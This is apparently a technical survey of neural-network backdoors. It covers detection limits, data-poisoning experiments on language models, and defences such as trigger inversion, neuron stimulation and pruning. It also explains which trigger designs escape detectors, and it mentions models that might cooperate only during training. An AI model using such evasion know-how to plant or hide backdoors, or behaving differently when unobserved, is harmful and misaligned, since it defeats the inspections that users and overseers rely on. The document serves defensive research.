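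This defence examines how the function reached its answer, which suggests looking for similarly rare events inside neural networks. Christiano and colleagues report an obstacle found by Thomas Read, who wrote a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every component of the formula still receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A defender who looked only for unusual activity in individual components would miss the backdoor, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it.

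The assumptions about the trigger limit how far these results apply to real attacks. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, and the triggered inputs may not resemble ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues used a bright corner pixel that never occurred in a clean image of a handwritten digit, so a random draw in step 2 could not have produced a triggered image. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in an analogy with models that might learn by themselves to cooperate only during training, and they acknowledge that nothing in that case corresponds to a randomly drawn trigger.

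### What poisoned labels can install

An attacker who poisons training data controls the finished function only indirectly, through the training algorithm. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits the possible triggers. The theorem applies if the trigger rule, which determines whether an input is a trigger, affects the model only through labels. The attacker pairs inputs that satisfy the rule with the payload and other inputs with normal answers, while the architecture, starting weights and random choices do not depend on the rule.

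Suppose training on 10,000 such examples produces a model that shows the payload on 95% of new triggers and 2% of other inputs. Anyone can then classify an input by running the model and checking for the payload, with an error rate of at most 5% on either kind of input. The whole procedure is a learning algorithm for the trigger rule, because it takes in labelled examples and produces a classifier for that rule.

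So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. If poisoning installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and reconstruct the rule equally well. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read a key that appears in the input, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

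Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The payload was a fixed sentence. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of all 16 numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender received the same number of labelled examples.

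The table gives their accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 poisoned triggers, where guessing would score 0.50. The first two rows give ranges across the four models, and the other rows give averages for three attacks from earlier research.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| All 16 positions with secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
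| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the hard rule, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many labels without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. The results fit the theorem, but the experiment is less demanding than the theory. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the failure shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn the rule. Half of all inputs were also triggers, whereas a real attacker would normally want triggers to be rare.

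The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident, but someone inspecting a newly downloaded model usually has none. One confirmed trigger would already show that the model is backdoored, and Kaneko states that the theorem concerns only reconstructing the rule. The theorem is most useful after an attack has been discovered, when a defender wants to block variants of the triggers already seen.

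Kaneko also tried to supply the missing examples automatically. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. A search method called PICCOLO proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses provided the labels. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that made the known payload more likely, so the result doesn't extend to an inspector who doesn't know the payload.

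### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) defend against backdoors without searching for a trigger or determining whether one exists. The defender uses the suspect model to build a new one that comes out essentially the same whether or not the suspect had a backdoor. The researchers compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Two of the four had helped prove the 2022 undetectability theorems.

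The simplest case is a task whose correct answer is a linear function of the input. Suppose the correct answer is 3x + 2 and the attacker has made the model output 100 when x is 4. The defender queries the model at x = 6 and x = 9 and gets 20 and 29. A straight line through these points gives 14 for x = 4, so the defender never has to query the model there. When the input consists of many numbers, the defender chooses two points on a line through that input so that each point on its own is a random input. The model has to be accurate on most inputs, so both outputs are probably correct. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

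This works even if the attacker chooses the input. A related technique called randomised smoothing queries the model at points close to the input, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model at all of those points. The linear method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number n of input values. However, extrapolation magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to n. With 1,000 input values, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the suspect model is within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. A version for polynomials magnifies errors far more.

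Goldwasser and colleagues give a method that cleans the whole model at once for some tasks with binary inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are switched on. The method applies when none of the task's non-zero weights is small. If the suspect model is accurate enough, a backdoor cannot hide any of the task's parities or add a false one of similar weight, so an established algorithm finds the same list of parities with or without a backdoor. The defender then re-estimates the weights from clean labelled examples.

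Decision trees of limited depth are among these tasks, but the suspect must be extremely accurate. For trees with 1,024 binary features and a depth of ten, it may be wrong on no more than about three inputs in 100 million. Just confirming an error rate that low would take tens of millions of labelled examples.

The proofs also assume that inputs are evenly distributed, either over all binary inputs or over a convex region of space. Photographs and sentences are not distributed this way, and nobody has shown that recognising images or writing text has the structure the proofs require. Still, some assumption about the task is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a theorem by Feldman that, if inputs can follow any distribution, querying a labelling function gives a learner essentially no advantage over seeing random labelled examples. The defender would then do about as well to ignore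 the suspect model and train a new one.

### The route by which a backdoor enters

These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because they concern different attackers. Kaneko sorts backdoors by how information about the trigger rule reaches the model, and Khilar similarly distinguishes attackers who construct the weights from those who must rely on training. The table applies this distinction to the main proofs.

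| Route into the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | Kaneko: poisoning can install only learnable rules, and a defender with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct them |
| Random numbers used in training | The 2022 theorem: no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor in a Random Fourier Features network |
| Direct changes to the weights | Choudhary and colleagues: no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored weights from weights with added noise, as the layers widen |
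| Direct choice of the function | Christiano and colleagues: no efficient defender can flag the trigger if the attacker can use obfuscated circuits |

Kaneko's theorem, in the first row, assumes that the defender starts with examples of the trigger, so it does not mean that an inspector can detect every poisoned model. The defender of Pichler and colleagues has no such examples, and no detector can succeed against all of their attackers, who also work by poisoning. Khilar describes the recovery of trigger tokens from weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but it fits only loosely because Khilar's inspector had no labelled triggers. The theorem therefore does not explain why Khilar's method worked.

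A poisoning attacker also has more freedom than Kaneko's theorem allows. The attacker could optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key, so that the inputs as well as the labels carry information about the rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way, but the theorem does not rule one out.

Removing a backdoor without first detecting it works no matter how the backdoor was inserted, because the guarantee depends on the task and on an accuracy the defender can measure. The guarantee therefore covers even undetectable backdoors, but only for the few tasks that meet its conditions.

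For other tasks, an inspector needs to know where the model came from to judge which proofs apply. If a trusted developer trained it on text from the internet, an outsider could have planted a backdoor only through the data, and a trigger based on a digital signature is unlikely. A model from an unknown vendor could contain a backdoor from any row of the table. The inspector usually cannot tell which from the weights alone, and can rely on the vendor's account of the training only as far as the vendor is trustworthy.

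## Experiments that search for the trigger

An inspector who cannot rely on a vendor's account of the training can search the finished model for a trigger. On image classifiers, researchers do this by trigger inversion, in which they choose an output and look for a change to the input that produces it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test that checks whether a network has a backdoor, identifies the class it targets and returns a candidate trigger. Most later methods keep the outline of that test and change one part.

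### One search per class

Making a clean network label every picture "cat" normally requires changing a large part of each picture. If the network has a backdoor for "cat", pasting in the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on all pictures can't be larger than the trigger. A class that needs an unusually small change is therefore suspicious.

The inspector needs the weights and some clean, correctly labelled images. For each class y, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and the pattern t that minimise

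ℓ(y, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t)) + λ‖m‖₁

averaged over the clean images x. Here f is the network, and ℓ is a loss that is small when the network answers y. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, so a patch that completely covers 16 pixels has a size of 16. The number λ sets how much the search cares about a small mask compared with a successful trigger. The search has four steps:

1. Start with an arbitrary mask and pattern, and paste them onto a batch of clean images.
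2. Use the gradient to find how the mask and pattern should change to lower the total.
3. Change all the values slightly in that direction and repeat, adjusting λ so that the final trigger sends more than 99% of the images to class y.
4. Record the size of the final mask and move on to the next class.

The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, because a gradient needs quantities that vary smoothly.

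Neural Cleanse then checks for an outlier among the mask sizes. Suppose a network has seven classes with masks of size 20, 50, 52, 60, 64, 68 and 75. The median is 60. The distances from the median are 40, 10, 8, 0, 4, 8 and 15, and their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then

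(60 − 20) / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 3.4

The method flags any class with a small mask and an index above 2, so it flags this one. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the class would score only about 2, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) treats an index above 2 as 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor, but this overstates the evidence. The 95% figure applies to one class at a time and assumes that mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged. Testing a clean network with ten classes would then produce at least one false alarm about 21% of the time, and testing one with 1,283 classes almost always would. An inspector can learn the real false-alarm rate only by testing clean models.

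Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean model had one below 2, so the normal assumption was too pessimistic here. However, in the backdoored YouTube Face model, the test flagged 23 untargeted classes as well as the targeted one. The table compares the sizes of the planted and recovered triggers.

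| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

### Equivalent and accidental triggers

In the first four models, the planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The recovered trigger appeared in the same place and looked roughly similar, though some pixels were missing or had other colours. The two Trojan models came from another team, which had designed the triggers to excite particular neurons. The triggers recovered from these two models differed from the planted ones in both position and appearance. Even so, every recovered trigger in the table worked more than 97.5% of the time.

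These differences arise partly because the search penalises large triggers, so it drops any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. The network may also never have learned the exact shape and colour of the planted trigger. If a backdoor depends on a few neurons, any pattern that excites those neurons will activate it, and the search returns the smallest such pattern it can find.

An equivalent trigger is often enough to repair a network. Wang, Yao and colleagues pasted the recovered trigger onto 20% of a sample of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the network a little further. On the traffic signs, attack success fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Further training on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in the four models with white squares. But a single search may find only one of several triggers. When the researchers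 planted nine squares in different positions, all targeting the same class, they had to search and repair three times before every trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

The search can also return a pattern that nobody planted. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a recovered "trigger" that looked like an airplane and made the network output "airplane". The paper also reports patterns that worked almost perfectly for classes without a backdoor. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that an attacker planted the recovered trigger.

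To separate the two cases, *Pick your Poison* compares how well the recovered trigger works before and after repairing the model. A planted trigger should stop working, whereas a small picture of an airplane may still make the repaired network output "airplane". If a pattern worked 98% of the time before the repair and 5% afterwards, an inspector would have good reason to suspect a backdoor. The comparison fails if the repair leaves the backdoor in place, as further training did in some of the image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues tested.

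A search can also miss a trigger that exists. Gradient methods may stop at a mask that no slight change improves, even though a much smaller one exists elsewhere. According to *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse sometimes misses ordinary patch triggers for this reason, so an inspector who finds nothing should repeat the search from different starting points.

### The cost of searching classes and pairs

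Finding a universal trigger, which works on every image, requires one search per class, while finding a source-specific trigger requires one search per ordered pair of classes. With 1,000 classes, that is 1,000 searches for a universal trigger and 999,000 for a source-specific one.

Each search on the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours to search for universal triggers in a network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. At the same speed per search, checking every pair of classes would take more than six years.

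Wang, Yao and colleagues had already shortened this search. On YouTube Face, the set of classes with the smallest masks was mostly stable after about ten rounds of optimisation. They therefore finished the search only for the 100 classes whose masks were smallest at that point, and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This reduced the time to 1.3 hours and left the anomaly index almost unchanged.

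The shortcut fails when the search for the targeted class starts slowly. In one TrojAI model with 14 classes, the targeted class still had a larger mask than most of the others after ten steps, and a rule that kept the best five classes dropped it. Across the first four TrojAI collections, this kind of early selection classified only 58% of models correctly on average.

Shen and colleagues' method, K-Arm, can return to a class that looked unpromising at first. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. K-Arm treats each search as a machine. It runs every search for two rounds. After that, it continues a random search 30% of the time and the highest-scoring search otherwise. The score is the speed at which the mask has been shrinking plus 100,000 divided by the mask's current size. Suppose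 two searches have each run for 20 seconds. One mask has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,000 and scores 100 + 100 = 200. The other has shrunk from 900 to 800 and scores 5 + 125 = 130. K-Arm continues with the larger mask, which a rule based on size alone would have dropped.

K-Arm also filters out classes before it starts searching. An attacker usually trains the network on triggered images from many classes, all labeled as the target class. The network therefore partly associates the ordinary features of those images with the target, which slightly raises the target's score on clean images. K-Arm keeps only the classes that rank in the top quarter of scores on at least 65% of the clean images, which left 20 of 1,000 classes on ImageNet.

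On 14 ImageNet models, half of them with a universal backdoor, the filtered version classified every model correctly and took 224 seconds per model. Neural Cleanse classified 71% correctly and took about 61 hours per model. In a test with source-specific backdoors, K-Arm also classified all 13 models correctly and took a little over an hour per model, while Neural Cleanse could not finish.

Searching every pair can be less accurate as well as slower, because it tests more pairs that have no backdoor but may still produce a small mask. In one clean TrojAI model, a small pattern resembling the symbol on one sign made the network mistake another sign for that one. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions. If two signs look alike, a small pattern can usually turn either into the other. With a planted source-specific backdoor, the reverse change tends to need a much larger pattern. This check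 raised K-Arm's average accuracy on the second to fourth TrojAI collections from 78% to 89%, compared with 57% for Neural Cleanse.

Those figures cover only clean models and models with patch triggers. K-Arm also replaces the outlier test with a fixed limit on mask size, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet. Shen and colleagues tested their settings on 40 TrojAI models. Someone inspecting a different kind of network would need labelled examples to choose a suitable limit.

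### Triggers that escape the size test

The size test becomes less reliable as the trigger grows. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32 × 32 images of traffic signs and found that the index fell below 2 once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on handwritten digits. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because with more classes it takes a larger change to move every image into an uninfected class, so a large trigger still stands out.

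Planting many backdoors also weakens the outlier test. In the traffic-sign model, it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. The search still worked, since every targeted class had a smaller mask than every untargeted one. An inspector who looked at the mask sizes or the recovered patterns might notice backdoors that the index did not flag.

A faint trigger can cover the whole image without being conspicuous. A pattern blended into a 32 × 32 image at 10% opacity has a mask size of 0.1 × 1,024 ≈ 102, about the same as a solid 10 × 10 patch. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tested an attack that adjusts the trigger's opacity. Across six image datasets, the targeted class's index ranged from 0.09 to 1.76, below the threshold, and the recovered triggers differed clearly from the planted ones.

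Lowering the threshold enough to flag both backdoored CIFAR-10 models in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) would also flag the clean one. The highest index was 0.81 in one backdoored model, 1.65 in the other, and 1.32 in the clean model. In the same paper, Neural Cleanse correctly flagged a model trained on another dataset but recovered none of the true triggers.

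Some triggers have no fixed pattern to recover. A warping trigger bends the picture slightly, so the new value of each pixel depends on the pixels around it. An input-dependent trigger uses a different pattern for each image. The smallest fixed pattern found for the targeted class may then be no smaller than those for other classes, in which case the outlier test misses the backdoor.

K-Arm's filter can still help with input-dependent triggers, because it examines the network's scores on clean images instead of looking for a pattern. In a small test with slightly different settings, it flagged all eight backdoored models and none of the eight clean ones. Shen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who suppresses the sign the filter relies on during training. K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%, and an ordinary accuracy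 test would probably reveal that drop.

### Searching inside the network

A trigger that looks different in every picture may still have a constant effect inside the network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) bases its method, FeatureRE, on this idea. Suppose an internal layer produces five values for each image, and the network outputs the target class whenever the fourth value is close to 7, regardless of the other four. All points with a fourth value of 7 form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible internal values. The inspector can search for this slice without knowing what the trigger looks like in the image.

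FeatureRE splits the network into a front part A, which turns an image into internal values, and a back part B, which turns those values into an answer. By default it splits the network at the last convolutional layer. It then looks for an image transformation F and an internal mask m that minimise

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t))

where t is now the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images. In other words, it replaces a few internal values of a clean image with the values that transformed images typically have there, and checks whether the answer changes to y. F is itself a neural network, so it can represent filters and warps as well as patches.

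Without further limits, the search could easily find internal values that no realistic image would produce. FeatureRE therefore requires the transformed image to stay close to the original, the selected internal values to be nearly the same for all transformed images, and the internal mask to stay small. If the recovered internal pattern changes the answer more than 80% of the time, the method reports a backdoor.

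Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this on four datasets and seven kinds of attack, including filters, warping and input-dependent triggers, and reported an average detection accuracy of 93%. The method needs only a small set of clean images, but it depends on the backdoor having a compact internal signature that is independent of the picture's normal content. It also limits how much the trigger may change the picture, so it could miss a drastic but natural-looking change.

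The same group's next method, UNICORN, moved the search into a learned representation of the image. Its recovered triggers have a high success rate, but this doesn't measure how well the method detects trojaned networks, because a pattern recovered from a clean network can work just as well.

FeatureRE and UNICORN both use gradients to adjust a network that transforms the image. This requires smooth intermediate values, which text lacks, so *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose triggers instead.

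### Results from 2026

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues called trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger, though it needed far more computation than weight analysis. This judgement covers several kinds of model and many refinements by the competing teams, so it doesn't mean the original Neural Cleanse is still reliable on its own.

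Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs it on image models whose backdoor becomes active after fine-tuning, with up to 300 optimisation steps per class. It adds a small penalty for masks with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The penalty favours compact patches, so this version of the test is reasonable for patches but poor for triggers scattered across the image.

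The clearest recent comparison of three inversion methods uses the sparse-direction backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues. Its trigger can change every pixel by a small amount. None of the three methods did much better than guessing, and FeatureRE's advantage was almost zero. Its earlier accuracy of 93% would mean an advantage of 0.86 in a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. But the two tests used different attacks, and the newer attack was designed to be hard to detect, so the drop doesn't show that FeatureRE is worse at finding the filters and warps in its original test.

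Choudhary and colleagues also mention two later methods, BTI-DBF and BAN, which make the search for internal patterns faster and more sensitive. Their experiment tested neither, so it doesn't show whether these methods would have found the backdoor.

The result of a search also depends on which version of the model the inspector examines. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* studies backdoors that become active when a user quantises the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on small devices. The paper warns that Neural Cleanse needs careful tuning for each dataset, model and trigger type. Where it gave stable results, the full-precision models had an index below 2. After quantisation, the index was above 2 in all four combinations of dataset and network for which the paper reports detection. An inspector should therefore search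 the version that people will use, and search again after any fine-tuning or compression.

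## Experiments that search the neurons and weights

An inspector with white-box access can look for the neurons that carry out a backdoor, or for the weights that connect them, without guessing what the trigger looks like. This can help with triggers that have no fixed pattern in the image. But a backdoor could use any combination of a network's neurons, so the inspector has a large number of combinations to search instead.

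### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, borrowed an idea from brain research, where an experimenter excites selected neurons with an electric current and watches the response. Their method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), assumes that a single neuron can switch on the payload. The inspector needs the weights and at least one clean image per class. The method has five steps:

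1. Run the network on a clean image and record the value of every neuron.
2. Choose one neuron, hold the others in its layer at their recorded values, and give the chosen neuron a range of new values.
3. Recompute the later layers for each value and record the score of every class.
4. Repeat this for all neurons and images, and keep the ten neurons that most clearly favour one class.
5. For each of the ten, search for a patch that excites the neuron, and test whether the patch changes the network's answers.

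In the paper's illustration, a neuron has the value 20 on a clean image. When ABS raises it to about 70, the score for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2. Because the trigger has to work on every image, the jump should appear on any clean image the inspector uses. A neuron that represents an ordinary feature tends to cause a large jump on only some images.

ABS therefore takes each class's smallest rise across all images, then subtracts the second-largest of these values from the largest. For example, a neuron that raises "airplane" by at least 9 and "ship" by at least 8 scores 1, and it probably represents something the two classes share. A neuron that raises "airplane" by at least 7 and no other class by more than 1 scores at least 6, so it is more suspicious.

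Step 5 is necessary because a neuron may cause a jump only at values that no input produces. In one digit classifier, stimulating a harmless neuron and a backdoor neuron had similar effects. A triggered input raised the backdoor neuron to 10.4, but no input raised the harmless neuron above 1.8, which was too low to cause the jump. ABS searches for a patch that excites the chosen neuron and leaves the rest of the layer nearly unchanged, then pastes the patch onto images not used in the search. The network's score is the share of those images that change to the suspected class.

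Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. The table gives the highest score among the clean networks and the lowest score for any type of trigger, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Highest clean score | Lowest backdoored score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 90 |
| German traffic signs | 65 | 93 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 90 |
| VGG-Face | 10 | 100 |
| Age groups | 38 | 100 |
| American traffic signs | 5 | 77 |

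Within each dataset, a threshold can separate the backdoored networks from the clean ones, although four of the six rows include only one clean network each. No single threshold works for all six, because one backdoored sign detector scored 77 and some clean CIFAR-10 networks scored 80. The patches behind the highest clean scores looked like deer antlers. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released ABS code uses a threshold of 88%, which would miss that sign detector. An inspector who knew how clean networks for the same task usually score could catch it.

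ABS appears to do far better than Neural Cleanse in the same paper, but the comparison uses different measures. With one image per class, Neural Cleanse found the target class in at most 33% of the networks with pixel triggers, while the triggers ABS recovered had average success rates of 95% or higher. The pixel triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse was already weak on CIFAR-10.

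In the original experiments, ABS was independent of trigger size only if the inspector allowed a large enough patch, though *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists this independence as an advantage without that condition. With a limit of 6% of the image, the recovered patches always worked when the planted trigger covered 10%, but only 33% of the time when it covered 14%. With a limit of 25%, they always worked at every trigger size tested. A higher limit should also make it easier to find a working patch in a clean network, so the inspector can't just choose the highest one.

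Without known clean models, a high score is hard to interpret. Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 30 networks from a public collection and recovered a patch that made one age classifier put 88.1% of test images in the 25–32 group. They considered the network suspicious or at least faulty, but could not confirm that anyone had planted a backdoor.

### From single neurons to groups

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation needed for ABS's stimulation step grows in proportion to the number of neurons. On the largest face-recognition network, ABS took about five hours.

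Scanning groups of neurons is much slower than scanning single neurons, because there are more groups and each one needs more tests. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) counts 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, which form about 11.6 million pairs and 1.8 × 10^30 groups of ten. If ABS tries 20 values for one neuron, it must try 20 × 20 = 400 combinations for a pair and about 10^13 for a group of ten. If scanning all the single neurons took an hour, scanning all the pairs at the same speed would take about five and a half years.

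ABS can therefore miss a backdoor that needs several neurons to act together. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a network whose backdoor works only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. ABS failed to detect it because no single neuron could switch on the payload.

However, training a network to spread its backdoor over many neurons doesn't always defeat the scan. Liu, Lee and colleagues trained networks with three penalties meant to stop any one neuron from standing out, and kept those that lost no more than about three percentage points of accuracy. ABS still detected all of them, but had to search for patches with 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. One possible reason is that neurons in later layers often combine signals spread over many neurons in earlier ones. If several neurons each detect part of a trigger and a later neuron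 combines their signals, stimulating the later neuron alone could reveal the backdoor.

### Pruning in place of a search over subsets

Pruning means removing neurons or weights from a network. To find the best set of neurons to remove from ResNet-18 by trial and error, an inspector would have to test 2^4,810 subsets, or about 10^1,448. An inspector who instead ranks the neurons by how suspicious they are and removes them in that order needs at most 4,810 tests.

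Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, ranked neurons by their average activity on clean inputs. They expected backdoor neurons to be among the least active, since clean inputs don't contain the trigger. They removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, least active first, until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

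The backdoors failed only after the researchers removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in that layer. Many neurons were inactive on clean inputs but not necessary for the backdoor, so inactivity alone is poor evidence that a neuron is part of a backdoor. The ranking also fails if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built such networks and responded by training the pruned network further on clean data. They call pruning followed by this training fine-pruning.

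Wu and Wang ranked neurons by their sensitivity to small changes in their weights and biases. A backdoor neuron may be inactive on a clean image, but slightly larger weights and a larger bias can activate it and make the network output the target class without a trigger. They tested this on three ResNet-18 networks, one clean and two backdoored. The changes moved the clean network's wrong answers towards a class unrelated to any attack, and moved both backdoored networks' wrong answers mostly towards the target class. An inspector might turn this into a detection test, but three networks are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate.

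Their repair method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, replaces the choice between keeping and removing a neuron with a number m between 0 and 1 that scales the neuron's incoming weights. The method looks for the values of m that minimise

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w and b are the weights and biases, and L is the average loss on clean images. The maximum covers all changes δ and ξ of up to 0.4 in either direction. The first term favours masks that keep the network accurate, and the second favours masks that keep it accurate even under the most harmful changes to its neurons. With α at 0.2, the second term counts four times as much as the first.

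The method can then use a gradient to adjust all 4,810 values at once, as Neural Cleanse does with its image masks. Suppose the values for two neurons start at 1 and end at 0.05 and 0.97 after 2,000 adjustments. The method removes neurons with values below 0.2, so it deletes the first and restores the second to full strength. The search may not find the best set of neurons, but it finishes in minutes.

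Wu and Wang compared their method with fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images for each repair. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After fine-pruning | After Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Clean accuracy before | After Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.97 | 5.34 | 0.45 | 93.73 | 90.20 |
| Pattern blended over the image | 100.0 | 65.39 | 0.46 | 94.82 | 93.44 |
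| Different for each image, one target class | 98.49 | 20.73 | 0.88 | 93.89 | 92.62 |
| Different for each image, many target classes | 92.88 | 32.36 | 0.86 | 94.10 | 92.79 |
| Patch in correctly labelled images | 99.94 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 93.78 | 92.67 |
| Faint stripes | 94.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 93.64 | 93.40 |

Removing more neurons did not always help. Against the blended pattern, the standard version removed 233 neurons and reduced attack success to 0.46%. A version that searched harder for harmful changes removed 296 but left attack success at 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that under strong changes, too many neurons look sensitive for the method to pick out those that matter to the backdoor.

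The number of neurons to remove also depends on the layer. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer cut the attack success rate to 0.43%. Removing 150 from a later, fully connected layer cut it only to 4.42% and reduced accuracy much more. The same backdoor can therefore depend on a few neurons in one layer and on many in another.

These results are strong evidence that pruning can repair networks with these six backdoors, but the method does not determine whether a network has a backdoor. Clean networks also have sensitive neurons, so the method could remove some of those neurons too.

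### A sparse subnetwork that keeps the backdoor

Pruning can also isolate a backdoor instead of removing it. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can learn the task equally well by itself. To find one, researchers train a network, delete the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, less than 0.03% are left after about 37 rounds.

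In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to poisoned training data. They pruned more than 99% of the weights from one CIFAR-10 network and found a subnetwork, which they call a "winning Trojan ticket", with an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the subnetwork had kept the backdoor but lost nearly all its ability to classify clean images.

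To locate this subnetwork along the pruning path, they compare each pruned network φ₁ with a copy φ₂ that has had ten more training steps. The Trojan score is

S = max E(aφ₁ + (1 − a)φ₂) − (E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)) / 2

where E is the error on the training data and a runs from 0 to 1, which blends one set of weights gradually into the other. Suppose the two networks have errors of 0.85 and 0.45, and the worst blend has an error of 0.88. The score is 0.88 − 0.65 = 0.23. The subnetwork with the highest score also had the highest attack success among the heavily pruned ones.

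Chen and colleagues propose the score as a detector because they expect it to be near zero without a backdoor. But the worst blend has at least as much error as the worse of the two networks, so the score is always at least half the difference between their errors. In the example, that difference accounts for 0.20 of the 0.23. A clean network could also get a high score if heavy pruning damaged it and ten training steps partly repaired it. An inspector would therefore need to know the usual scores of clean networks pruned to the same degree.

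The trigger was much easier to recover from the isolated subnetwork than from the full network. Chen and colleagues ran a search similar to Neural Cleanse on both, starting from random noise instead of clean images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. A smaller recovered trigger makes the target class stand out more.

| Planted trigger | Size recovered from full network | Attack success | Size recovered from subnetwork | Attack success |
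|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| Coloured patch | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
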